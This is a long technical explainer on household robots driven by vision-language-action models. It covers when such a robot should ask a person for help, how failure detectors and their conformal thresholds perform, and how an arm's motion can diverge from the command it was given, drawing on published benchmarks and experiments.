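People reported the highest workload when the robot never asked, because they had to keep checking on it. About one alert a minute was easier for them than none. Their trust in the robot didn't differ significantly between the three conditions.

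At KnowNo's help rate in the office kitchen, a ten-minute task with 20 decisions would produce about 13 questions, which falls between the two alert conditions. But the participants had agreed to supervise a robot for half an hour, and someone making dinner may lose patience sooner. The exploring robot also took about 11 seconds on average to resume after an alert from the learned policy, so at that rate 13 questions would take up more than two of the ten minutes.

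Even with the learned policy, 37% of alerts didn't lead to useful help. These weren't necessarily wrong answers, since people could ignore an alert.

### A helper who is wrong 5% of the time

A truthful person can still give a wrong answer. She may mishear the question, misremember which bowl is metal, or say "the left one" while facing the robot, when her left is the robot's right. Ren and colleagues suggest that future work account for such mistakes.

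For a single decision, the correction is simple. Let ε be the share of cases in which the right option is missing from the set, h the help rate, and 5% the share of answers that are wrong. Then

> failure rate ≤ ε + 0.05 × h

With ε at 15% and a help rate of 67%, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 15% to about 18.4%. To keep the 15% bound, the engineer would have to lower ε to about 11.6%, and slightly further because a lower ε also produces more questions.

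Long tasks suffer much more. If each of 20 decisions has the same help rate and wrong answers are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − (1 − 0.05h)²⁰:

| Help rate | Added failures per 100 single decisions, at most | Chance of a wrong answer in 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 10% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 26% |
| 67% | 3.4 | 49% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 64% |

If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the robot's, then at a help rate of 67%, an episode with a promised success rate of 85% would go entirely to plan only about 43% of the time. The actual rate should be higher, because someone who sees the arm going to the wrong bowl can say so. Having the robot repeat the answer back before moving ("the metal bowl, right?") would catch some mistakes earlier.

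This also weakens one of conformal prediction's main attractions, which is that a poor model can reach the same success rate as a good one by asking a perfect helper more often. When the helper is fallible, every extra question is another chance for a mistake, so the success rate again depends on the quality of the model.

Perfect answers also have limited value. In Physical Intelligence's figures for Hi Robot, replacing the high-level policy with an expert raised average instruction accuracy from 76% to 100%, but task progress only from 81% to 89%. Many wrong commands probably did little damage because a new one came a second later. On those tasks, even asking about everything and always getting the right answer would probably add only about eight points of task progress.

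Pathak and Krishna weigh the cost of questions directly. Their simulated helper is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. A correct action costs 1, a question costs 3, and a wrong action adds 10. If the robot would be right with probability p on its own, the expected costs are

> act: 11 − 10p
>
> ask: 6 − 1.5p

With p at 0.4, acting has a penalty of 7.0 and asking 5.4, so the robot should ask. With p at 0.8, the penalties are 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act. The penalties are equal when p is about 0.59.

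Putting a metal bowl in the microwave is much worse than wasting an attempt. If the penalty for a wrong action were 100 instead of 10, the robot should ask whenever p was below about 0.91. The threshold never rises above about 0.94, however large the penalty, because beyond that point the helper's wrong answers would cause more mistakes than her right answers prevented.

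## When the command is right and the motion fails

A helper can correct only the command, so a task can still fail in the arm's motion even if the helper never makes a mistake. In KnowNo's hardware trials in an office kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87% of trials, above its target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. In the sorting trials, where the target was 75%, the arm planned correctly in 76% of trials and completed 74% of the tasks.

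If a wrong plan never completes the task, then

> task success = plan success × execution success

Execution therefore succeeded for about 87% of correct plans in the kitchen (0.76/0.87) and about 97% at the sorting table (0.74/0.76). Ren and colleagues put the kitchen figure at around 86%. At the table, 50 trials produced 38 correct plans and 37 completed tasks, which matches the one failed pick-and-place they report.

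Reliable motion was easy to achieve at the sorting table. An image-segmentation model outlined each toy, the software aimed the suction gripper at the point on the toy farthest from its outline, and the team put clear tape on the donut and the waffle so the suction would hold. In the kitchen, most motions came from RT-1, a learned policy that works from raw camera images. For some hard tasks, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, the team used scripted motions and assumed the objects' positions were known.

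To complete 85% of the kitchen tasks with this arm, the robot would need the right plan in 0.85/0.874, or about 97%, of cases. The acceptable share of wrong plans would fall from 15% to under 3%. With 400 calibration cases and no extra safety margin, the threshold would be the tenth-lowest probability that the model gave to a correct option, instead of the 60th-lowest. The robot would ask many more questions to compensate for the arm dropping things. Questions also can't raise task success above 87%, so even a robot that asked about every step couldn't reach 90%.

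SayCan had the same gap between planning and execution. Ahn and colleagues scored the two separately on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, the robot chose the right steps for 84% of the instructions and completed 74%. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Moving to the real kitchen lowered the planning score by three points and the execution score by 14.

### Ten steps at 95 percent

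A robot that clears a table needs every step to work. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that ten steps all succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

To finish 85% of ten-step tasks, each step would have to succeed 98.4% of the time.

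In this calculation, the robot gets only one attempt per step. If it detects every failure and can try once more, again with a 95% chance of success, each step works 99.75% of the time and the robot finishes about 98% of ten-step tasks. If it detects only 70% of its failures, it finishes about 84%. Detecting failures can therefore help as much as a considerably better grasp, if a second attempt is possible. The arm can reach again for a bowl that slipped back onto the counter, but not for one that broke on the floor.

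### Why a dropped bowl doesn't trigger a question

Suppose the command is "pick up the plastic bowl", and the bowl slips out of the gripper. The high-level policy receives new images showing the bowl back on the counter. It might assign "pick up the plastic bowl" a probability of 0.94, with no other command passing the threshold of 0.21. The prediction set then contains one option, so the robot acts without asking.

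The rule has worked by its own standard, because the right command is in the set and no answer from a person could improve it. The score measures whether the words fit the request and the scene, so a slippery bowl doesn't affect it.

In a system built like Hi Robot, a failed grasp can turn into a loop. The bowl slips, the high-level policy finds the gripper empty, and it outputs the same command again. Shi and colleagues' formula for the high-level policy doesn't include a count of earlier attempts, so the fifth attempt looks much like the first. If the robot asks only when the subtask changes, it doesn't even compute a prediction set during the loop.

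VLAs also behave like this without a high-level policy. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for VLAs, describes robots that repeatedly missed a grasp until time ran out. In other runs, the arm missed the object and started the placing motion with an empty gripper. Those robots had received the whole job as one instruction. In a hierarchical robot, the high-level policy has to issue a new command before the arm starts placing, which provides a natural point for a check.

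Repeating a command is often sensible, since many second attempts work. But each miss makes it more likely that the problem is permanent. Suppose one bowl in ten is too wide for the gripper, and an attempt at any other bowl works 60% of the time. After one miss, the chance that the bowl is too wide is 22%. After three misses, it is 63%. Software could count how often the gripper closes on nothing and stop the robot after the third time. That would catch this loop, but not a bowl that is about to slip or an arm that has frozen halfway.

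### What failure detectors measure

More general detectors compute a score throughout the motion and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. They differ mainly in where the score comes from.

One possible sign of failure is disagreement between overlapping action chunks. Suppose a policy plans 16 actions, carries out eight and then plans again. The last eight actions of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments. If the old plan passes a jug on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the arm may be about to hit the jug. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use this signal in a monitor called Sentinel. Two single plans can differ by chance, so Sentinel samples a batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the batches. It adds up these distances from the start of the run, so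 slight but constant jitter eventually triggers the alarm too.

This part of Sentinel, called STAC, can't detect a robot that is consistently wrong, such as one that has stalled or smoothly puts an object in the wrong place. For these cases, Agia and colleagues give a vision-language model the video so far, the task description, the time elapsed and the time limit, and ask whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o averaged 14 seconds per reply, which they consider acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs urgent help. They report that the two parts together detected over 97% of failures, 18% more than either part alone. In the loop with the slippery bowl, the video check is probably more useful, since each attempt may be smooth.

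Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compare several plans sampled at the same moment. Their detector, FIPER, measures the entropy of the plans, which is low when they form tight groups and high when they scatter. Variance would be misleading because it is also large when half the plans grasp a bowl from the left and half from the right, even though both ways work.

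FIPER combines this with a measure of how unfamiliar the scene is. A small network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to reproduce its output on observations from successful runs. The second network's error is small for familiar observations and large for new ones, so it indicates novelty. The alarm goes off only when both scores are high over a short period. Römer and colleagues chose this rule because a policy can often cope with a new scene, and its plans may scatter briefly in a successful run.

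In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared nine scores for detecting failures. The most consistent one used only observations. They trained a model to turn observations from successful runs into standard random noise. If the model turns a new observation into unusually large numbers, the observation is probably unlike those from successful runs. Computing this score took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 sampled plans.

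Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that set off the alarm and the share of successful runs that didn't. Guessing gives 50%. Taking the best score in each test, balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and about 74% on real robots that folded towels and wiped up spills.

Those detectors worked with policies trained for a single task. A VLA receives many different commands, so a detector that treats every unfamiliar scene as a failure would raise many false alarms. The detector in *SAFE* instead uses the VLA's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before it produces an action. In some VLAs, these features moved into the same region during failures on different tasks. A network with one or two layers learns to turn the features into a failure score from runs that people have labelled as successes or failures as a whole, not step by step. Running the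 detector adds less than a millisecond per step.

To test the detector on a real arm, the team collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks. They measured how often the detector scored a failed run higher than a successful one, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It reached 86.8 on tasks it had trained on and 64.2 on new ones. The score on new tasks matters more for a household robot, and it isn't very good.

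The same experiment tested the signal closest to KnowNo's scores, the probabilities that the VLA assigned to its own action tokens. Four versions of this signal scored between 46 and 54 on new tasks. At least for this VLA, confidence in the next motion barely predicted whether the task would succeed.

Training a detector on failures requires the robot to fail many times first. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids this by measuring how far a VLA's last-layer features lie from those of its training data. It also checks whether overlapping action chunks agree, using only chunks the robot generates in normal operation. This saves the time needed to sample extra plans. In the tests for *SAFE*, sampling ten plans instead of one slowed π0 by a factor of about 1.5.

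### A limit on false alarms

All of these scores need a threshold, and most of the detectors set it by conformal prediction on successful runs. In a simple version, an engineer records 19 successful runs, takes the highest score from each and sets the threshold at the 18th smallest of these 19. The chance of a false alarm at any time during a new successful run is then at most 2/20, or 10%, by the ranking argument behind KnowNo's threshold.

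Failure scores often rise during a normal run, which makes a constant threshold too generous at the start. Xu and colleagues therefore let it change over time, as does *SAFE*:

> threshold at time t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful runs at time t, and h_t is a margin. The method makes the margin wide enough that a new successful run stays below the line from start to finish with probability 1 − α. The user chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of false alarms.

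As with commands, the guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. On new tasks, the detector in *SAFE* gave more false alarms than α allowed on three of the five benchmarks. Xu and colleagues crumpled a towel and put an unfamiliar spatula next to it, but kept the thresholds from tidy towels. Many of their scores then set off the alarm in most of the successful runs. They point out that these runs were often slow and jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by changing the runs used to train and calibrate such a detector.

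An engineer who puts one of these detectors under a high-level policy also has to decide when its clock starts. A time-dependent threshold is meaningless if t = 0 is sometimes the start of a reach and sometimes the middle of a pour. The clock should probably restart whenever the subtask command changes, but not when the high-level policy repeats the same command. The calibration runs would have to follow the same rule.

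### No limit on missed failures

A conformal threshold limits false alarms, but it is set using only successful runs, so it can't limit how many failures the detector misses. With α at 10%, a detector that outputs random numbers would raise an alarm in about 10% of successful runs, as intended, but it would also miss about 90% of failed runs. Römer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own guarantee.

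Their results show what the choice of threshold does in practice. They averaged over five tasks and over settings that aimed for false alarms in 1% to 10% of successful runs:

| Alarm rule | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| both scores high, time-varying band | 72% | 16% | 47% of the time limit |
| both scores high, constant threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% |
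| both scores high, separate threshold for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| either score high, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

FIPER's best overall results come from the third row, but the guarantee doesn't apply to that row's rule, which sets a separate threshold for each moment. This limits false alarms at any one moment, but a long run has many moments when a false alarm could occur. The guarantee does apply to the rules in the first two rows. Their false alarm rates still exceed 10%, probably in part because many test runs used altered objects or positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

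The false-alarm rate also doesn't indicate how much to trust an alarm. *SAFE* describes a score above the band as grounds to declare a failure "with nominal confidence 1−α", which a reader could take to mean that 90% of alarms are real when α is 10%. In a kitchen where 87 of 100 correct commands succeed and 13 fail, a detector that gives false alarms in 10% of the successes and catches 70% of the failures would raise about nine false alarms and nine real ones, so only half of its alarms would be real. A better arm would lower that share, because there would be fewer failures to detect.

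Engineers could also limit missed failures if they had failed runs that resemble future ones. With 19 such runs, they would take the highest score from each and set the threshold at the second lowest of those 19 scores. The probability that a new failure stays below the threshold and is missed would then be at most 2/20, or 10%. But the threshold might be so low that most successful runs cross it too. Only a score that separates failures from successes well could meet the limits on both missed failures and false alarms. Representative failures are also harder to collect than successes. Engineers can make a robot drop bowls in a laboratory, but a failure at home may have a cause they didn't test, such as a cat getting in the way.

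### How early the alarm comes

An alarm at the end of a run counts as a detection, but it comes too late for a person to help. FIPER's alarms came, on average, 30% of the way through the time limit, which would be 18 seconds into a task with a one-minute limit. That average includes only the failures FIPER detected, and it doesn't show whether the alarm came before or after the mistake.

For *SAFE*, people watched recordings of failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. The detector often raised its alarm before that point. In one set of simulated tasks, it flagged 40% of the failures after the very first time step. Nothing can have slipped by then, so the detector must be responding to the task or the starting scene. Such an early alarm could be especially valuable for a robot that asks questions. The VLA computes its internal features while it produces the first action chunk,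 so the software could check the detector's score before the arm executes that chunk.

Alarms about slips come later. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulations, the score crossed the threshold as the object left the gripper. An alarm at that point is too late to save a bowl but early enough to stop the robot from continuing to the microwave with an empty gripper. They also ran STAC without Sentinel's video check, and it usually raised its alarm only after an average successful run would have finished.

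Some failures have no clear starting point. A frozen arm may recover, and an arm that moves correctly but slowly may fail only because time runs out. *FailureSpot* (2026) trains its detector on labels for individual moments and compares the time of the alarm with the time the failure began. *VLA-Scope* (2026) instead predicts how the whole run will end, using the motions so far, the VLA's internal features and an estimate of how unfamiliar the opening scene and instruction are.

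### What to ask for after a failure

When the alarm goes off, the robot has no reason to ask "Which bowl did you mean?" because the person has already answered that. If the bowl is still within reach and this was the first miss, the robot can try again. After several misses, another attempt won't give it what it needs.

The owner can often help physically by turning the bowl around, moving it closer or putting it in the gripper, which requires no knowledge of robots. She can also change the goal by saying "use the glass bowl instead". That turns the problem back into a choice of command, which the high-level policy and its prediction set can handle. If the low-level policy has learned phrases such as "move to the left", as YAY Robot's has, she can use them to correct the motion itself.

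The papers on detectors mostly assume a trained operator. In *SAFE*, after an alarm, either the robot stops or a human monitor takes control. Römer and colleagues also mention switching to a safe fallback behaviour and asking an expert to demonstrate the task. A demonstration could help the robot do better next time, but few households have the equipment to record one.

The robot should be careful about explaining what went wrong, because if it wrongly says a bowl is too slippery, its owner may dry a bowl that is actually too wide. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests whether a failure detector can also identify the type of failure. On real robots, the detector identified the right type 54% to 57% of the time under conditions it had trained on. Under new conditions, it was right 13% to 22% of the time, compared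 with 20% for random guessing.

It is safer for the robot to report what its software has recorded: "I've tried to pick up the plastic bowl three times, and my gripper is still empty. Can you hand it to me, or should I use another one?" The robot can report the number of attempts and the state of its gripper without diagnosing the failure, and the owner can act on either suggestion.

She may also look over and find nothing wrong. Perhaps half of all alarms are false, so "carry on" has to be a possible answer, and the software has to reset the detector when she gives it. STAC and one version of the detector in *SAFE* add up their scores from the start of the run. Without a reset, the total would still be high when the arm started moving again, and the robot could call her back a second later.

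## When the motion does not match the command

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot that has to put a can of soup and some butter in a basket. The robot correctly writes that the next step is to pick up the soup, but its arm picks up the cream cheese. Many failure detectors could miss this error because they look for jerky, stalled or unfamiliar motion, and this grasp may be as smooth as any in the training data. Asking a person wouldn't have helped either, because they would have read the text and approved it.

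### Four kinds of mismatch

In some cases the command hardly affects the arm. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, put π0.5 in familiar simulated scenes and told it to pick up a different object from the one it had learned to pick up there. Over 50 trials, its grasps were spread around both objects. When they gave no command, most grasps still landed around the learned object.

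In other cases the words do affect the arm but send it to the wrong object. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, asked several models to put orange juice on a plate. When an orange was nearby, all of the models often moved the wrong object. The word "orange" probably steered the arm towards the fruit.

Rewording a command can also change the motion, even when the meaning stays the same. Wu and colleagues trained a version of π0 that completed "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it" in 90% of 50 trials. When they changed the instruction to "switch the stove on and set the moka pot on the stove", it succeeded in 32%.

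Finally, the command may leave out something that matters. "Pick up the plastic bowl" doesn't specify where to hold it, and if the bowl is full of soup, a gripper that closes on the rim may dip into the soup. This motion matches the command but not what the person intended, so comparing the motion with the words can't catch the mistake.

### When one scene means one task

Fang, Feng and colleagues trace the first problem to the way people collect robot data. A scene usually allows many tasks, but the recordings show only a few of them. If every recording at one counter shows the arm lifting the metal bowl, with the label "pick up the metal bowl", a network can predict the motion from the images alone. The label doesn't improve the prediction, so training does not teach the network to use it.

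They express the problem with Bayes' rule:

> P(motion | images, command) ∝ P(motion | images) × P(command | motion, images)

The first factor is what the arm would do without a command, and the second is how well the command fits each motion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that from the images alone the arm would reach for the metal bowl with probability 0.95 and the plastic bowl with probability 0.05, and that a command fits a reach for the named bowl ten times as well as a reach for the other. After "pick up the plastic bowl", the weights are 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for plastic and 0.95 for metal, so the arm goes to the plastic bowl only 34% of the time. After "pick up the metal bowl", it goes to the metal bowl more than 99% of the time. This robot would look almost perfect in a test that used only the trained command. For the arm to reach the plastic bowl 95% of the time when asked, the command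 would have to fit that motion 361 times as well as the other.

The simplest test for this problem is to remove the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues did this on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that researchers often use to train and test VLAs. OpenVLA-OFT, in the table, is another VLA.

| Model | Success with instructions | Success without | Success without, one fixed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
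| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

The last column covers the part of LIBERO where every task takes place in the same scene, so the images can't reveal the task. Success there was high with instructions and fell sharply without them. The models can use instructions, but in most of LIBERO they can succeed largely without them.

*LangForce* (2026) describes a more extreme version of this test, in which a model received no instructions during training or testing. The model completed 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions.

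A model can also tie a word to the wrong feature of its training data. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports this in GR00T-N1.6, a later model in NVIDIA's series. In training, "red" was paired with a downward motion. When the red object was at the top in the test, the arm still moved down in response to "red". The model followed 100% of the instructions that gave a position, such as "top", but only 5% of those that gave a colour. Someone who had watched it respond to "red" in the original layout could easily have concluded that it recognized the colour.

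The vision-language model inside a VLA often understands more than the arm's behaviour suggests. Fang, Zhang and colleagues asked PaliGemma, the model π0 is built on, text questions about similar instructions and objects, and it showed considerable understanding before any robot training. They conclude that training on robot actions doesn't fully preserve this ability.

Subtask labels probably reduce the problem. In Hi Robot's finely labelled recordings, the same sandwich counter appears with dozens of different commands, so the words help to predict the motion. This may be part of why Hi Robot's arm followed an expert's typed commands so well. But if the operators always picked up the bread before the lettuce, the next command is still largely predictable from the images.

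### Measuring where the arm goes

Hi Robot measures instruction accuracy from the command text, so the metric can't detect a motion that doesn't match the command. "Pick up the plastic bowl" gets full marks even if the arm lifts the metal one.

Black and colleagues tested whether the arm itself followed commands. They set out five objects in two kitchens new to π0.5 and told the robot to move one, for example "put the scissors in the drawer". They placed the target farther away than the other four objects, so a robot that grabbed the closest one would do badly. The language-following rate is the share of trials in which the robot chose the named object, which should be about 20% for a robot that couldn't interpret the command. The success rate is the share in which it also put the object in the right place.

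The familiar objects were new examples of categories from the training data, such as tongs, cups and cutting boards. The unfamiliar ones came from categories that weren't in it, including a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles. Physical Intelligence published these rates for the full model and for versions trained without some of the data:

| Training data | Familiar: followed | Familiar: succeeded | Unfamiliar: followed | Unfamiliar: succeeded |
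|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| no web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| no laboratory data from other robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| no data from fixed arms in homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

With familiar objects, the full model chose the wrong object in 14% of trials, but when it chose the right one, it nearly always completed the task (0.83/0.86, or about 97%). Wrong choices were therefore much more common than failed motions. A better gripper would hardly have raised the success rate, and a detector for dropped objects would have missed most of the failures.

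Unfamiliar objects scored higher, but this doesn't show that they are easier, because the familiar score averages a drawer task and a sink task, while the unfamiliar objects appeared only in a drawer task. Comparing the scores down each column is more informative. Web data didn't change the command-following score for familiar objects but raised it from 80% to 94% for unfamiliar ones, presumably because the web contains pictures of funnels and the robot recordings don't. Without the recordings of fixed arms in homes, the robot did only somewhat better than chance at choosing the right unfamiliar object.

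The language-following rate measures whether the arm does what the user asked, without checking whether it follows the subtask command in between. If π0.5 turned "put the scissors in the drawer" into "pick up the tongs" and then picked up the tongs, the trial would count as a failure even though the motion matched the command. To learn whether the arm will carry out a command that a person has approved, an engineer has to hold the subtask command fixed and check the motion against it.

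### INT-ACT and changed wording

Fang, Zhang and colleagues built INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks, and ran each model 72 times per task. They recorded whether the gripper came close to the right object (which they call intention), whether it grasped that object, and whether the robot completed the task. π0, fine-tuned on a large public set of robot recordings, averaged 84.5% on intention, 54.4% on grasping and 30.4% on task completion.

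π0 failed to reach the right object here about as often as π0.5 did with familiar objects in its kitchens, but it failed far more often after reaching the right object. The two tests used different models, objects and measures, so the similar rate may be a coincidence. The comparison still shows that neither fault is always the more common one, so a robot needs to be checked for both. Intention is also a lenient measure, because an arm that passes over the plastic bowl on its way to the metal one can count as having reached the right object.

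Fang, Zhang and colleagues then changed the commands without changing the task. These are π0's results before and after each change:

| Change to the command | Reached the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| less common verbs | 99.0% → 88.9% | 77.8% → 63.9% | 47.6% → 38.5% |
| a description, such as "purple object", instead of the name | 99.0% → 95.5% | 77.5% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 43.1% |
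| an added "not" or "don't" about an irrelevant object | 95.9% → 71.9% | 65.2% → 44.4% | 46.5% → 22.2% |

When the command described the object instead of naming it, the arm still nearly always went to the right object but grasped it much less often. Unusual wording can therefore make the arm clumsier without changing where it goes. SpatialVLA, another model in the test, was affected more by new verbs, which lowered its rate of reaching the right object from 100% to 52.1%.

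The row with "not" matters most for a robot that asks questions. A person asked "Which bowl, plastic or metal?" may well answer "The plastic one, not the metal one", which is the form of command that had the worst effect. If software passes that answer straight to the low-level policy, the word "metal" may draw the arm to the wrong bowl. Translating the answer into the usual label, "pick up the plastic bowl", is safer.

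Training π0 on paraphrases helped only partly. New verbs no longer reduced how often it reached the right object, but task completion still fell from 56.6% to 45.1%. Descriptions and negations lowered performance about as much as before, or more.

Indirect descriptions and distracting objects together could be much harder for the models than either alone. When Fang, Zhang and colleagues replaced "carrot" with a phrase about a rabbit's favourite vegetable, the models rarely touched a wrong object. When they also put a toy bunny on the table, wrong attempts rose sharply, especially for the fine-tuned π0. Across all the tasks that combined the two difficulties, this model reached the right object in only 38.9% of runs.

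A separate language step can prevent some of these mismatches by turning an unusual request into familiar wording. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, rephrasing the instructions lowered success from 85% to 73% for π0 alone, but only from 89% to 86% for a version that first wrote out its next step.

### Commands that go against habit

LIBERO-CF, a benchmark by Fang, Feng and colleagues, keeps LIBERO's scenes but changes the command to a different task that the robot could do there. Its 50 tasks include picking up objects that had only been part of the background or that were missing from the fine-tuning data. In each run, the researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the target object and whether the robot completed the task, both for the commanded task and for the one it had learned in that scene.

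| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the command | Touched the usual object | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

π0.5 completed the wrong task more than four times as often as the right one. These weren't clumsy runs. A monitor that checked only whether the robot had finished a task would have recorded most of them as successes.

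The same model family followed 86% of requests in Physical Intelligence's kitchens. The difference fits the training-data explanation. Physical Intelligence trained its model in about 100 homes with varied tasks, while the LIBERO version was fine-tuned on scenes that each had few tasks. Fine-tuning a good general model on recordings of one kitchen could therefore make it worse at following commands there.

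The familiar object caused some of the failures. When Fang, Feng and colleagues removed it from one group of scenes, the three models touched the named object in 64.4% of runs on average, up from 39.0%, and completed 40% of tasks, up from 20%. The robots were capable of many of these motions but didn't perform them while the familiar object was in view. In a kitchen, putting the metal bowl in a cupboard might help more than giving a clearer command.

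The problem also appeared on a real robot arm. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of taking the middle of three identical cups and one each of taking the left and right cups. The fine-tuned model went to the correct cup in 20% of trials when told to take the left one and in 30% when told to take the right one.

More varied demonstrations are the most direct remedy, and even a few can help a lot. In a small test on four neglected tasks, with ten trials each, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one demonstration per task and 22 with two.

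Fang, Feng and colleagues also strengthen the effect of the words at run time. Their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, computes the motion once with the command and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

> a = a_without + ω × (a_with − a_without)

Suppose the gripper would move 10 cm to the left, towards the metal bowl, without a command, and 2 cm to the left after "pick up the plastic bowl". The command shifts the motion 8 cm to the right, but the gripper still heads towards the metal bowl. With ω = 1.5, the shift grows to 12 cm, so the gripper moves 2 cm to the right. If ω is too large, the arm overshoots, and the researchers found that strong guidance makes it less accurate.

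The better version of the method trains a separate model to generate motion without a command. It raised π0.5's rate of touching the named object on LIBERO-CF from 30.8% to 46.3%, and its success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%. Computing an action chunk took about 133 milliseconds instead of 80. The real arm succeeded in 30 of 40 trials when the method was combined with two demonstrations per task. The method can't supply a skill that the robot lacks, though, and on LIBERO-CF the arm still touched the usual object more often than the named one.

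One variation, fine-tuning π0.5 with the instruction randomly left out of some examples, backfired. On one group of tasks, the resulting model touched the named object in only 9.5% of runs, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary model. Physical Intelligence also left out parts of the prompt at random when training π0.7. It used much broader data, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to test how π0.7 responds when a subtask command conflicts with its usual behavior. The company calls following prompts for new tasks one of the toughest generalization challenges for such models.

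### Checking the motion against the text

Guidance makes a match more likely, but nothing in it checks whether the motion matches the command. Wu and colleagues add such a check. Their method, SEAL, generates several possible motions for the same text and carries out one whose predicted result fits it. The underlying robot policy is a version of π0 that alternates between text and motion. Its text lists the whole plan, the steps already completed and the next step, such as "pick up the soup". SEAL then works in three stages:

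1. The policy samples ten motion sequences for this step. Each continues until the policy is ready to write text again, so it covers the whole subtask instead of a single action chunk.
2. A simulator predicts what each sequence would do. This happens alongside the sampling, because the policy needs new images as the motion unfolds.
3. GPT-4o receives the text of the step, an image from the start of the task and the predicted final images from two cameras. It answers whether the step has succeeded. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes, without waiting for the rest.

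In the soup example, some of the ten sequences may end with the cream cheese in the gripper and others with the soup. GPT-4o should reject the ones that end with the cream cheese, and the arm never performs them.

The table shows the success rates after training on the largest of three datasets, with 50 trials per task:

| Test | π0 without text steps | With text steps | With text steps and SEAL |
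|---|---|---|---|
| familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| rephrased instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| other objects added or replaced | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| new background and camera position | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| new combinations of learned tasks | 16% | 38% | 53% |

In a separate comparison on familiar tasks, using the smallest dataset, the text was always correct, but the robot completed only 92% of the tasks without SEAL and 96% with it. A person checking the text would have found nothing to correct. The failures included imprecise grasps as well as wrong objects, and SEAL filters out both, so its gains don't come only from reducing mismatches between text and motion.

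SEAL can only choose among motions that the policy produces. If 60% of the sampled motions go to the right object, ten samples will almost certainly include one. If only 2% do, all ten will miss it 82% of the time. This probably explains why SEAL raised success from 30% to 82% when the robot had to put cream cheese and tomato sauce in the basket, but only from 2% to 4% for milk and tomato sauce. With the smallest training dataset, SEAL did not help with new combinations (16% success, compared with 18% without it).

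The results also depend on unusually good predictions. All the experiments took place in simulation, and SEAL predicted each outcome with copies of the same simulator, so the chosen motion always turned out as predicted. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of the kitchen, and either could wrongly predict that the gripper will close on the soup. π0.7's subgoal pictures couldn't provide these predictions, because the image model generates the pictures from the subtask command. They would show the plastic bowl in the gripper even if the arm was about to take the metal one.

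GPT-4o makes mistakes too. Wu and colleagues found that it sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, and that it did worse when other things blocked the view. Its instructions don't specify where the robot should grasp an object. For a bowl or a pot, it has to accept a grip on any part, even if the gripper is in the soup. If the person cares where the robot grips, both the text and the verifier's instructions have to include that requirement.

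Going from one sample to ten raised the average computing time per step of motion from 147 to 347 milliseconds. Each query to GPT-4o took 7 to 10 seconds, but the average stays low because one query covers a whole subtask. A physical robot would have to wait for the answer before starting each subtask. Over 20 subtasks, the waiting would add at least 140 to 200 seconds to the time for the predictions. A faster verifier would shorten the wait, and the robot could reserve the check for subtasks where using the wrong object would be dangerous.

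SEAL and asking a person correct different mistakes. If the text names the metal bowl by mistake, SEAL will make the arm more likely to take it. A person can correct the text, but without a check on the motion she can't be sure the arm will follow it.

### When an approval misreports what happened

Suppose the robot asks which bowl to use, the owner approves "pick up the plastic bowl", and the arm takes the metal one. If the software records only commands and answers, the log will show the robot's question, the owner's choice of the plastic bowl and the robot's move to the next step. Anyone who later used the log to investigate a damaged microwave would wrongly conclude that the plastic bowl was inside it. The record of the owner's approval is also misleading, because she approved the command but would have refused what the arm did.

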